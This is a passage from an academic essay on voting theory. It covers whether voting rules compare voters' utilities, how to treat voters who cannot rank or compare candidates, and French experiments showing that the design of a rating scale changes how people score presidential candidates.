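Lehtinen denies that any voting rule contains an interpersonal comparison of utility. As Myerson's point implies, voters cannot express such a comparison on a ballot. The officials who add up the ballots could be comparing utilities only if the marks matched the voters' utilities, and voters have reasons to mark their ballots differently.

In the election with five voters, for instance, the minority may actually rank the candidates B, A, C. Honest ballots would elect A by 8 points to 7, so the two minority voters write B, C, A to lower A's score, and B wins by 7 to 6. The two-place gap that decides the election then reflects a tactic rather than a strong preference. Scores can mislead in the same way. In Arrow's example, voters 1 and 2 had utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. If C has no chance of winning, they do best by giving A 1 and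 B 0, and their ballots then provide no more information than plurality votes for A.

Lehtinen adds that strength of preference can affect plurality elections, because it influences which voters are willing to abandon a favourite who has no chance and vote for a tolerable front-runner. If a rule compared all the information that affects its result, even plurality would compare strengths of preference, which Lehtinen considers absurd. On this view, whoever evaluates the outcome makes the comparisons, and makes the same ones for every rule. In the election with five voters, if h is 1.2 times g, A is the better winner and the Borda count elected the wrong candidate. If h is twice g, majority rule elected the wrong one. An evaluator needs to know the ratio to say which rule failed, but officials don't need it to apply either rule.

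Defenders of ordinal methods also compare voters. Saari argues that when three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the rankings should cancel out and leave a tie, because this treats the voters' preferences equally. Lehtinen replies that if the first voter has much more at stake than the others, there is a case for electing A. Calling the tie fair therefore involves a judgement about how to weigh the three voters.

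Lehtinen's comparisons also depend on such a judgement. He argues that when theorists evaluate elections, no voter's utility should count more than twice as much as another's, since larger differences would make it hard to explain why everyone has one vote. This limit rests on a principle of equality, not on evidence about voters. The dam election, where the average stakes were 2 and 1, is just within the limit, but an election in which losing a home mattered ten times as much as the other side's gain would exceed it.

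Lehtinen's argument does not refute Baccelli's, because they use "comparison" for different things. Baccelli describes how a result depends on the information that goes into it. Under the Borda count, a two-place gap on one ballot outweighs a one-place gap on another, whether or not the voters were sincere. Lehtinen asks what would make the result good for the voters, which no counting rule can determine.

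### Where the two families differ

Every method in the table below compares voters, if that only means comparing some fact about one voter with some fact about another. Sensitivity to a third candidate does not distinguish ordinal from cardinal methods either. The table assumes that voters report their preferences honestly and do not change one candidate's score or grade when their view of another candidate changes.

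| Method | What it compares across voters | Can A and B swap places if one voter's numbers change but not their order? | Can they swap if only views of C change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | How many are on each side | No | No |
| Borda count | Places in a ranking | No | Yes |
| Relative utilitarianism | Shares of each voter's range | Yes | Yes |
| Range voting | Points | Yes | No |
| Majority judgment | Grades | Yes | No |

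Only the column about one voter's numbers separates the two families of methods. It matches Baccelli's test for welfare comparisons, which is whether a rule uses anything about a person's utilities beyond their order. The same test applies to the grades in majority judgment, although Balinski and Laraki deny that these are utilities. Felsenthal is therefore right that range voting uses information that ordinal methods do not, and that anyone who reads its totals as welfare has to explain why one voter's points are worth as much as another's.

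But ignoring that information does not make an ordinal result neutral between voters with different stakes. In the election with five voters, majority rule would elect A even if each of the two who prefer B stood to lose ten times as much as each of the other three stood to gain. Felsenthal can defend A as the majority's choice without comparing anyone's gains, but to call A the better result for the five voters taken together, Felsenthal would have to claim that h is less than 1.5 times g.

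## Whether one voter's preferences can be put on a scale

We can decide whether h is less than 1.5 times g only if we assume that each voter's gain from one candidate over another is a definite amount. Some voters may have no such amount to report. People who score candidates without hesitation can still mean different things by their scores, and others cannot say which of two candidates is better, let alone by how much.

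### What a score of 60 could mean

Suppose Maya gives A 100 points, C 60 and B 0. If she is reporting a lottery utility, she would be as happy with C for certain as with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. If she is reporting how satisfied she expects to feel, she expects to gain 60% as much satisfaction from having C instead of B as from having A instead of B. She might also be reporting a degree of approval, like a mark for how well C would do the job.

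The first two meanings can give different scores because lottery utilities also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose Maya scores A at 100 and B at 0, and expects C to bring her 36% of the satisfaction that A would. She dislikes gambling, and her lottery utility is the square root of her satisfaction. Since √0.36 is 0.6, her lottery score for C is 60, while her satisfaction score is 36. Which score she reports can decide an election. If the only other voter gives B 100, C 50 and A 0, then A and B each have 100 points. C wins with 110 if Maya reports her lottery utility, but comes last with 86 if she reports her satisfaction.

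Scores that express degrees of approval need not use either end of the scale. Maya might think all three candidates are weak and give them 50, 35 and 20. She could also score each candidate by the percentage of issues on which they agree with her, but then a disagreement about parking would lower a candidate's score as much as a disagreement about a war, unless she gave the issues different weights.

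### Candidates who are hard to compare

Now suppose Maya is choosing between G, who has the better climate policy, and T, who has the better tax policy. She knows both programmes well but doesn't think either candidate is better overall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes two difficulties a voter might have in judging candidates. Two things are incommensurable if they have no common cardinal scale. The ancient Greeks could see that a square's diagonal is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not say exactly how much longer. Two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. If candidates are incommensurable but comparable, a voter can rank them but not score them. If they are incomparable, she cannot rank them.

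Maya might be indifferent between G and T. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for this in 1986, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Economists already had a version of it, which Luce published in 1958 and credited to Raiffa.

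Suppose T+ is candidate T with an added promise that would save Maya £10 a year. She prefers T+ to T. If she were indifferent between G and T, she would have to prefer T+ to G as well. But the extra £10 isn't enough to make her prefer T+ to G, so she is not indifferent between G and T.

The argument assumes that T+ is better than T. Some philosophers think an improvement in one respect can be too small to make something better overall, as when a novelist adds two mildly insightful lines to a book. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, reply that if the lines are enough to make the book more insightful, there is no clear reason why they would not also make it slightly better. They defend the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all others.

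Chang has objected to that principle because a life with more pleasure and the same amount of meaning might be worse for being unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz answer that balance is then another respect in which the life is worse. They treat cases of "too much of a good thing" similarly. If Maya thinks a carbon tax can be too high as well as too low, she should judge candidates by how close their proposed rates are to the ideal, not by how high those rates are.

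Other philosophers accept Maya's reaction but explain it differently. John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, so it may be neither true nor false that G is better than T. Critics have found many counterexamples to a principle about comparisons that his argument depends on. Others defend the same view as the simplest explanation, because we already know that evaluative words are vague. Chang thinks that G and T could be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and we could improve the sculptor by small steps until we reached Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that any one small step could make the sculptor incomparable with Mozart. Donald Regan denies that there is a problem. He holds that, of any two well-specified things, either one is better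 or they are exactly equal, so Maya needs to think more about how G and T compare.

No set of scores can express Maya's view. She has to give T+ more points than T. If she gives G fewer points than T+, her ballot ranks T+ above G. If she gives G at least as many points as T+, her ballot ranks G above T. Either way, she reports a preference that she doesn't have. Ordinal methods that require a complete ranking have the same problem, even if they allow ties. A plurality ballot avoids it, because voting for G doesn't imply a view about how the other candidates compare, or even that G is better than T+.

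Several sets of numbers can represent Maya's preferences. Suppose she scores the candidates separately on climate and taxes, and thinks climate should have between 40% and 60% of the weight.

| | Climate | Taxes | Overall, if climate has 40% | Overall, if climate has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 90 | 30 | 54 | 66 |
| T | 30 | 90 | 66 | 54 |
| T+ | 30 | 93 | 67.8 | 55.2 |

T+ scores higher than T for every weight Maya allows, while G scores lower than both at one end of the range of weights and higher than both at the other. This applies Sen's treatment of uncertain weights between people to the weights within one person. A score of 60 for G would be the middle of a range from 54 to 66, and nothing in Maya's preferences makes the middle more accurate than the ends.

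Gaps like this may seem to expose Maya to the same losses as a person with circular preferences. Over three elections, she might vote for T+, then for G, who is not worse than T+, and then for T, who is not worse than G. She would have moved from T+ to T, who she knows is worse. Broome replies that this is not puzzling if she has changed her mind in the meantime. Sen separately defended choosing any option as long as no available option is better. By that standard, Maya may vote for G or T+ when all three are running, but not for T, because T+ is better.

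### Issues as voters inside one person

Maya's table scores both climate and taxes out of 100, but many things voters care about are harder to measure. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, study how to combine several respects into one overall ranking by treating each respect like a person in Arrow's theorem.

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya covers candidates compared in several respects that are measured on different types of scale. Suppose Maya can measure tax policies on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, but can only put candidates in order of honesty. As in Arrow's theorem, she wants a rule that always gives a complete and transitive ranking, ranks a candidate above any other who is worse on both issues, and compares two candidates using only their own measurements. She also wants a ranking that doesn't suddenly reverse when the measurements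 change slightly, and that stays the same when either scale is changed. Khmelnitskaya proved that any such rule must ignore either taxes or honesty.

The reason is similar to the one behind Sen's theorem. Suppose T is better on taxes and G is more honest. Changing the scale can turn a tax advantage of 10 points into one of 1,000, and honesty has no distances. The rule must therefore resolve every such conflict between taxes and honesty in the same way, regardless of the size of the advantages. It can't call them all ties, because that would violate transitivity, as it did with two voters. If taxes always decide, honesty could at most break ties. But then a tiny change in tax policy could overturn any advantage in honesty, which the condition on sudden reversals rules out.

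Hedden and Nebel consider several ways to escape this result:

- **Allow cycles.** Maya could prefer whichever candidate is better on more issues. With three candidates and three issues, her own preferences could then go round in a circle like those of Condorcet's three voters.
- **Allow gaps.** She could rank one candidate above another only if the first is at least as good on every issue and better on one. Hedden and Nebel are reluctant to take this route, because they are sympathetic to the view that "better" always yields a complete ranking.
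- **Choose only a winner.** Someone who has to cast one vote doesn't need to rank the losers. Hedden and Nebel think this helps in some cases, but cannot explain how we compare things that we are not choosing between.
- **Compare across issues.** They find this unappealing, since it seems senseless to ask whether a country's elections are freer than its civil liberties are secure.
- **Give some issues absolute priority.** This means accepting sudden reversals. Maya would vote for the more honest candidate however small the difference, and consider taxes only to break ties. Few voters seem to be like that.

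They prefer the answer that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits aggregation. Like Morreau and Weymark, they object to the requirement that the ranking stay the same under every permitted change to the numbers.

The theorem therefore rules out one way of calculating Maya's overall preference from separate measurements, but it doesn't prove that she has no overall preference. She might have an exchange rate between issues, such as being willing to pay exactly £200 more in tax for a certain cut in emissions, which could provide the basis for an overall scale. The small-improvement argument gives a better reason to doubt that she has such a rate, because someone with an exact rate would notice when a £10 difference changed which option they preferred.

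Walasek and Brown (2023), writing about the psychology of choice, argue that people have no universal scale of value. They think people compare options only with respect to particular values, which vary with their goals and current state. They conclude that Arrow's theorem therefore limits how rational an individual's decisions can be. If they are right, Maya might score G higher after a flood than after receiving her tax bill, without learning anything new about either candidate.

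### Evidence from an Ohio election

Election results don't directly show how many voters cannot rank two candidates, because those voters may still vote for one of them. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, worked out what can be inferred from the results. They give each candidate a lower and an upper utility for each voter. A voter prefers one candidate to another if the first candidate's lower utility is above the second's upper utility. If the two ranges overlap, the voter cannot rank the candidates and may choose either.

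In a race between two candidates, the share of voters who definitely prefer a candidate cannot be larger than that candidate's share of the vote, but it could be much smaller. A result of 52% to 48% could occur whether every voter has a definite preference or none does.

To narrow this down, Beresteanu and Rigotti look for something that affects votes without affecting preferences. Ohio changes the order of names on the ballot from precinct to precinct. Suppose a candidate gets 52% of the vote when listed first and 47% when listed second. At most 47% of voters can definitely prefer this candidate, since those who do would vote for the candidate in either position. Likewise, at most 48% definitely prefer the opponent. At least 5% of voters, the difference between 52% and 47%, must therefore have no definite preference.

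Beresteanu and Rigotti applied the method to precinct results from Lorain County for two Ohio Supreme Court races in 2018. These races were suitable because the ballot did not show the candidates' parties, which makes the order of names more likely to matter. More than 20% of people who went to the polls did not vote in these races. Beresteanu and Rigotti found that the order of names had a "noticeable, yet small" effect on their estimates.

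The people who skipped these races add a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose 20% skip a race, and at least 5% of the rest have no definite preference. If everyone who skipped it had a preference, the minimum share without one in the whole group is 4%. If none of them did, it is 24%. Beresteanu and Rigotti also consider assuming that registered partisans would vote only for their own party's candidate, which sets a minimum for the share of voters with a definite preference.

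The method assumes that being listed first doesn't make anyone like a candidate more, though it still works if the order changes some preferences, as long as it changes votes more. A more serious limit for our purposes is that the method cannot distinguish voters who find two candidates incomparable from those who have never heard of either. In a judicial race without party labels, many voters are probably in the second group. They might form a clear preference after five minutes of reading, whereas Maya has already done the reading. The Ohio results are therefore good evidence that some votes don't reflect a ranking, but weak evidence that values such as climate and low taxes are incomparable.

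Upper and lower utilities also cannot represent some preferences among more than two candidates. Let G+ be a slightly improved version of G. If Maya prefers T+ to T and G+ to G, each improved candidate's range must lie entirely above the original's. If T's upper utility is no higher than G's, she must then prefer G+ to T. If it is higher, she must prefer T+ to G. So this model cannot describe someone who prefers each improved candidate to the original but prefers neither T+ to G nor G+ to T, although the range of weights in Maya's table can.

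### Counting the comparisons voters do make

Some range-voting ballots let voters leave a candidate unscored, but a blank also omits comparisons the voter can make. If Maya leaves G blank, she can't say that G is better than a candidate who is worse on both climate and taxes. Officials also have to decide how to count a blank. In the Orsay experiment, Balinski and Laraki counted it as "to Reject".

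Heitzig, in *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, proposes instead asking voters, for every two candidates, whether the first is at least as desirable as the second and whether the second is at least as desirable as the first. Two yeses mean that the voter finds the candidates equally desirable, and two noes mean that the voter is undecided. Heitzig argues that officials must allow such gaps, because people judge candidates by several criteria and may reasonably prefer one candidate to another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion. Even if a voter can rank all the candidates on each criterion, combining those rankings can produce any ranking with gaps.

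Officials must then decide whether to count undecided voters when they calculate a majority. Suppose 30 voters prefer G to T, 20 prefer T to G and 50 are undecided. G has the support of 60% of the voters with a preference, but only 30% of all voters. Heitzig suggests that undecided voters may want to leave the decision to people who know or care more about it, which is a reason to exclude them from the total. But that describes the uninformed voters in Ohio better than it does Maya, who may care more about both issues than most people.

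Other methods extend scoring rules to voters who compare only some of the options. *Voting with Partial Orders* (Endriss and Fioravanti, 2024) uses the example of a person who ranks Instagram above Facebook and Facebook above TikTok, ranks Gmail above Yahoo, and makes no other comparisons among these five apps and Uber. It describes several versions of plurality and a version of the Borda count that gives each app one point for every app the person ranks below it.

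| | Borda: apps beaten | Plurality: 1 if nothing beats it | Plurality: apps beaten, if nothing beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Facebook | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gmail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yahoo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uber | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Borda version compares apps that this person could not compare, which partial ballots were meant to avoid. It puts Instagram a point ahead of Gmail and gives Uber the same score as TikTok, even though TikTok lost to two other apps. Subtracting losses from wins would put Uber above TikTok, with scores of 0 and −2, but would still put Instagram ahead of Gmail. The simplest version of plurality treats Instagram, Gmail and Uber alike but ignores the preference for Facebook over TikTok. Counting each pair separately, as Heitzig does, is the only one of these approaches that adds no comparisons that the person did not make, but majorities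 on separate pairs can form a cycle.

### When dictatorship returns

It seems possible to get around Arrow's theorem by letting society, as well as voters, leave some pairs of candidates unranked. The Pareto rule in *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, ranks one candidate above another if every voter does, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. This rule respects unanimous preferences, satisfies independence and has no dictator.

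But the Pareto rule gives every voter a veto. If Maya prefers A to B, society can rank A above B or leave them unranked, but it cannot rank B above A. Pini and colleagues call a person with this power a weak dictator. They prove that with at least two voters and at least three candidates, any rule that respects unanimity and satisfies independence has a weak dictator if society's ranking meets one further condition. The condition is that either all the top candidates, meaning those that no other candidate beats, are equally good, or all the bottom candidates are equally good.

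A complete social ranking always meets this condition. Because it leaves no pair unranked, a weak dictator's preferences always become society's, which makes that person a dictator in Arrow's sense. Letting voters leave pairs unranked therefore does not prevent dictatorship if society's ranking must be complete.

Pini and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that only choose winners. If a rule always elects a candidate who is everyone's sole favourite, and a winner never loses by rising on voters' ballots, then there is a voter who always has at least one of their top candidates among the winners. A rule that elects every candidate at the top of somebody's ballot satisfies this, but it would rarely produce a single winner. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, show that such results are part of a wider pattern. Under some conditions, the only available rules follow whatever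 the members of a fixed group agree on, and under slightly stronger conditions that group has one member.

Majority rule can avoid weak dictators when voters' preferences are restricted. Pini and colleagues use a strict version in which G beats T only if the voters who prefer G outnumber those who prefer T and those who are undecided combined. With 30 voters for G, 20 for T and 50 undecided, neither candidate beats the other. They prove that this version produces a transitive ranking if voters' views are similar enough that no way of filling in their missing comparisons could create a cycle. It also produces one if voters make very few comparisons, for instance if each voter who compares any three candidates only picks out one as better than the other two. Society's ranking then never contains a chain such as A above B above C, so it cannot violate transitivity. Neither condition is likely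 to hold in a large election with many candidates and some well-informed voters.

### Whether comparing less should mean counting less

A voter who ranks ten candidates compares 45 pairs, while another voter might compare only one. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study rules that weight each comparison according to how many comparisons the voter makes. These rules differ only when some voters leave pairs uncompared, because when everyone ranks every candidate, the weights make no difference and all the rules elect the Borda winner.

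The simplest rule gives every comparison the same weight. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that it is the only one of these rules that follows the majority on a pair of candidates whom nobody compares with anyone else. The alternative is to give each voter a total weight of 1, divided equally among their comparisons. It is the only one of these rules under which voters never change the result by pooling their views when they make equally many comparisons, with no overlap or conflict between them. Suppose one voter prefers G to T, a second prefers T to G, and a third prefers X to Y and has no other views. G and T are tied. If the second and third voters each submit both of their preferences, T beats G by 2 to 1 under equal weights. If each voter's weight is divided, the two preferences for T count for half each, and the tie remains. Pooling can still benefit a voter when the voters involved make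 different numbers of comparisons, and no rule of this kind prevents that. If a voter with two comparisons pools views with a voter who has one, dividing the weights raises the total weight on each of the first voter's comparisons from 1/2 to 2/3.

No rule of this kind can both follow the majority on such isolated pairs and ensure that voters with equally many comparisons gain nothing by pooling. For example, if three voters prefer T to G and also compare X with Y, while two voters only compare G with T and prefer G, dividing each voter's weight equally among their comparisons gives G 2 and T 1.5, so G wins even though most voters prefer T.

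Each rule treats voters equally in one sense. Dividing the weights gives everyone the same total influence, but someone who compares only G and T then counts 45 times as much on that pair as someone who ranks all ten candidates. It also penalises people for answering more questions. Weighting every comparison equally gives people who answer fewer questions less influence overall, but as much as anyone else on the pairs they do compare. This seems the better rule for choosing between G and T, because people shouldn't count for less on that pair just because they also have a view about X and Y. However, it rewards people for inventing comparisons.

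Both rules treat a voter who is undecided about a pair as if they had not voted in that contest. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) examines a principle that gives such voters more of a role. It represents each person by a set of utility functions, like those produced by Maya's range of weights. Under this principle, if nobody thinks that T is at least as good as G, because some people prefer G and the others are undecided, society must not rank T at least as high as G. If everyone clearly agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, the principle implies that whichever utility function we pick from each person's set, some weighted sum of those functions must be among the ones society uses, so society cannot ignore any part of a voter's uncertainty.

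Suppose Noah puts G 10 points above T, while Maya puts G anywhere from 12 points below T to 12 points above, depending on which weights in her range are used. With Noah and Maya weighted equally, G's total lead runs from −2 to 22, so society's ranking of the two is undecided. If Maya were treated as absent, G would win on Noah's vote alone.

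## How voters use rating scales in experiments

Adding Noah's 10 points to Maya's range assumes that a point means the same to both. To study how people use points, French researchers have set up a second polling booth beside the official one on election day, where volunteers score the presidential candidates. The scales differ from place to place or from ballot to ballot.

### Four scales in 2012

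Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, tested four scales in five polling stations during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election. They wrote to all 5,371 registered voters in advance and invited the 4,319 who turned out, of whom 2,340 (54%) took part. Each participant filled in an approval ballot, which uses the scale 0, 1, and also scored the ten candidates on a longer scale: −1, 0, 1 in Louvigny, a village in Normandy; 0, 1, 2 in Saint-Étienne; and 0 to 20, as in French schools, in Strasbourg. A blank counted as 0 everywhere.

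Each place had its own scale, so a difference between scales could be a difference between places. The volunteers also leaned left. About 41% of those who disclosed their official vote had chosen the Socialist François Hollande, who won 29% nationally. The researchers therefore used only the 1,294 ballots with a stated official vote and weighted them to match the national result. A ballot from a supporter of the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen had a weight of 4.67 in Strasbourg and 1.23 in Saint-Étienne. These weights correct for how people voted, but not for other differences between places, such as those between a Norman village and Strasbourg.

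The table gives the weighted averages, with ranks in brackets, from *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017).

| Candidate | Official national vote | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 28.6% (1) | 0.49 (1) | 0.94 (1) | 0.14 (1) | 9.45 (1) |
| Sarkozy | 27.2% (2) | 0.40 (2) | 0.85 (3) | −0.10 (4) | 7.72 (4) |
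| Le Pen | 17.9% (3) | 0.27 (5) | 0.67 (5) | −0.34 (8) | 4.94 (6) |
| Mélenchon | 11.1% (4) | 0.39 (4) | 0.78 (4) | 0.06 (3) | 7.91 (3) |
| Bayrou | 9.1% (5) | 0.39 (3) | 0.91 (2) | 0.11 (2) | 7.94 (2) |
| Joly | 2.3% (6) | 0.27 (6) | 0.46 (6) | −0.17 (5) | 6.80 (5) |
| Dupont-Aignan | 1.8% (7) | 0.11 (8) | 0.32 (8) | −0.33 (7) | 3.37 (9) |
| Poutou | 1.2% (8) | 0.13 (7) | 0.32 (7) | −0.28 (6) | 4.07 (7) |
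| Arthaud | 0.6% (9) | 0.08 (9) | 0.26 (9) | −0.39 (9) | 3.52 (8) |
| Cheminade | 0.3% (10) | 0.03 (10) | 0.12 (10) | −0.49 (10) | 2.21 (10) |

Hollande won on every scale, but Le Pen ranked from fifth to eighth depending on the scale. Sarkozy, who was second in the official vote, ranked fourth on two scales.

Voters rarely contradicted themselves by approving one candidate but giving a higher score to another whom they did not approve. This happened on 3.8% of ballots in Saint-Étienne, 3.4% in Louvigny and 8.9% in Strasbourg, where the long scale left more room for error. The averages in the table exclude these ballots. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), however, which uses nine French election datasets, reports many cases in which voters placed a disapproved candidate above an approved one. Some of those datasets contain rankings instead of scores, and many voters ranked only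 their favourites, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why −1, 0, 1 is not 0, 1, 2

Baujard and colleagues found that voters used the scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 differently, although adding 1 to every mark turns the first scale into the second and leaves the order of the totals unchanged. They call two scales linearly equivalent if the results match after this shift, as they should if voters treat the scales as the same three options with different labels. They rejected linear equivalence in their tests. The average mark on the scale −1, 0, 1 was 0.82 after adding 1, compared with 0.56 on the scale 0, 1, 2.

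| Scale | Lowest grade | Middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| −1, 0, 1 | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| 0 to 20, grouped as 0–6, 7–13 and 14–20 | 60% | 23% | 17% |

Much of the gap could come from blanks, which counted as the middle grade in Louvigny and the lowest in Saint-Étienne. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1 minus the share of lowest grades plus the share of highest grades. Louvigny's average was 0.26 higher because its share of lowest grades was 0.22 smaller and its share of highest grades was 0.04 larger. Blanks could account for the 0.22, but not for the additional highest grades, because a voter has to mark a box to give one.

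The approval ballots provide a better test, since voters presumably score the candidates they approve. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, 73% of voters gave the top grade to every candidate they approved. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, 53% of voters gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they approved and a lower grade to none. People seem to think that supporting a candidate requires a positive number, and the −1, 0, 1 scale has only one.

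The negative label raised some candidates' marks more than others'. An equal rise would have done no harm. Bayrou received the lowest grade from 35% of voters when it was 0 and from 17% when it was −1. Hollande's share fell from 42% to 26%, and few voters can have left him blank because they had no opinion of him. Le Pen's fell only from 60% to 57%. Eva Joly, the Green candidate, received the top grade from 8% of voters on one scale and 20% on the other.

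Baujard and colleagues explain this by how voters felt about each candidate. People who rejected Le Pen were willing to give her a −1, but many who merely didn't support Bayrou were unwilling to give him one. The researchers connect this reluctance to a 1991 finding by Norbert Schwarz and others that people rating their success in life in opinion surveys avoid negative numbers, perhaps because they take a negative number to mean failure and a low positive one to mean only a lack of success.

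Changing the value of the top grade would not undo the effect. On the scale −1, 0, 1, Le Pen would return to fifth place only if each 1 counted as about 7.5 points. But Bayrou, who came second on both three-grade scales, would already drop behind Mélenchon once each 1 counted as about 2.8 points.

The longer scale made less difference. When grouped into three bands, the marks out of 20 had almost the same distribution as the marks on the scale 0, 1, 2. About two thirds of the marks out of 20 were multiples of 5, and the researchers suggest that nine levels would suit most voters better than 21. Their conclusion that length hardly matters as long as no grade is negative may be too strong, because only 387 people took part in Saint-Étienne and real differences can go undetected in a sample that small. For example, Le Pen's share of top grades was 27% there and 19% in Strasbourg, but the difference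 was not statistically significant.

### Random ballots in 2017

For the 2017 election, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, changed the design in two ways. They handed out different scales at random within the same polling stations, so the groups using each scale differed only by chance. They also counted a blank as the lowest grade on every scale, so voters now had to mark a box to give an unknown candidate a higher grade.

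In Strasbourg, 1,016 volunteers each received one of four scales. The table shows average scores for seven of the eleven candidates, with 1 added to the averages from scales that started at −1.

| Candidate | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 (plus 1) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1, 2 (plus 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
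| Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The negative grade helped the six candidates with no chance of winning. All six did significantly better with it on the three-grade scales, and five did on the four-grade scales. Jacques Cheminade, whom few voters knew much about, saw his average more than double on the three-grade scale. Le Pen's average didn't change significantly in either comparison. Many voters who did not support a minor candidate still preferred to give that candidate a 0 rather than a −1.

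This is strong evidence that labels affect marks, because the effect appeared in two separate comparisons and neither blanks nor differences between cities can explain it. The evidence that labels can change the winner is weaker. Mélenchon led on the scale 0, 1, 2 and the Socialist Benoît Hamon led on −1, 0, 1, but each group had only about 250 voters, and Mélenchon led on both four-grade scales.

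Baujard and colleagues tested the effect of scale length in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy, where 350 people scored candidates from 0 to 3 and 311 from 0 to 5. As a share of the maximum, the average scores of the five leading candidates barely differed between the two scales. Two little-known candidates scored higher on the longer scale, François Asselineau with 0.09 instead of 0.06 and Cheminade with 0.08 instead of 0.06. The researchers treat this as a sign that longer scales favour obscure candidates. But with eleven candidates and a 5% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about one significant difference in every two experiments, and a third little-known candidate, Jean Lassalle, showed no significant gain.

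The length of the scale had a much clearer effect on how much of it people used. On the scale from 0 to 3, 83.5% of voters used the full range, compared with only 65% on the scale from 0 to 5. Nearly everyone gave at least one candidate a 0, so the voters who didn't use the full range were not giving even their favourite the top grade, which reduced their influence.

Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for this kind of voting, likens such restraint to "abstaining just a bit". This fits the defence of range voting that people may choose to use less influence than they have. The experiment casts doubt on that defence. Random assignment gave the two groups the same mix of voters, yet more than twice as many in one group gave up part of their influence. Because the number of boxes on the ballot caused this difference, it is hard to describe it as a free choice about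 how much say to have.

### Numbers and words in 2022

In a test described in *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg* (Igersheim, 2022), 933 volunteers each received one of two ballots at random. One asked for scores from −1 to 4, and the other for six verbal grades, from "Très bien" (very good) down to "à rejeter" (to reject). A blank counted as the lowest grade on both. After discarding incomplete ballots, the researchers had 443 ballots with scores and 421 with verbal grades.

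The two groups used the bottom of their scales almost equally often. Le Pen received −1 from 76.7% of the scorers and "to reject" from 77.4% of the graders, and the figures for Mélenchon were 19.6% and 19.7%. The gap was under six percentage points for all twelve candidates. Some of this agreement comes from the shared rule about blanks. The groups' use of the top grade matched less well. Macron received a 4 from 14% of the scorers, but a "Très bien" from only 8% of the graders. Replacing numbers with words may make some voters less willing to give the top grade.

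Mélenchon won with both ballots, as he had in the official vote at these two polling stations. Le Pen came third in the official vote there, but tenth on scores and eleventh under majority judgment.

These volunteers were much further to the left than the country as a whole, but the researchers also surveyed a nationally representative sample online. In *Élection présidentielle 2022* (2024), Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon conclude that the same candidate would have won under the official system, approval voting, scoring or majority judgment. With two of the three alternatives, the other candidates also finished in much the same order as in the official vote. Earlier French experiments had found larger shifts, and the researchers attribute the change to how voters now see the candidates. The effect of a voting method on the result thus depends on who is running, and the effects measured in 2012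 may not carry over to another election.

### What the marks leave open

According to *Dataset Description*, by Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, 1,002 of the survey's 1,972 participants scored the candidates from −1 to 4, and all participants were also asked for a "sincere" opinion of each candidate from 0 to 20. A blank on the second question meant having no opinion, so researchers can distinguish ignorance of a candidate from rejection. They can also compare one person's scores on two scales, whereas the 2012 and 2017 designs only let them compare a person's approvals with one set of scores.

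Even this would not reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose a voter turns opinions into marks by the rule

mark = a + b × opinion,

where a reflects how lenient the voter is and b how far the voter spreads the marks. If Ann puts G 3 points above T, then b times the difference in her opinions is 3. She may have a mild preference and a large b, or a strong preference and a small b. If she then puts G 12 points above T on a longer scale, her b has become four times as large, but we still don't know what it was to begin with.

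The 2017 experiment avoids this problem by assigning ballots at random and comparing groups. Opinions were the same on average in each group, so a systematic difference in marks must come from the scale. The results show that scale design changes how people vote and can change candidates' standing.

People also fill in the same scale differently. While 65% of voters used all of the 0-to-5 scale, 35% did not. Those 35% could be strict markers or people whom no candidate impressed, and the ballots fit either explanation or any mixture of the two. The French data also don't measure whether the election matters more to one voter than to another.

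### Imaginary candidates and calibrated ballots

Researchers who study happiness have the same difficulty when one person rates their life 8 out of 10 and another rates theirs 6. One remedy is to ask both people to rate the same thing. This can be something neutral, such as the darkness of a grey square, or a vignette, which is a short description of an imaginary person's life. The researchers then use the differences between these ratings to adjust the ratings people give their own lives.

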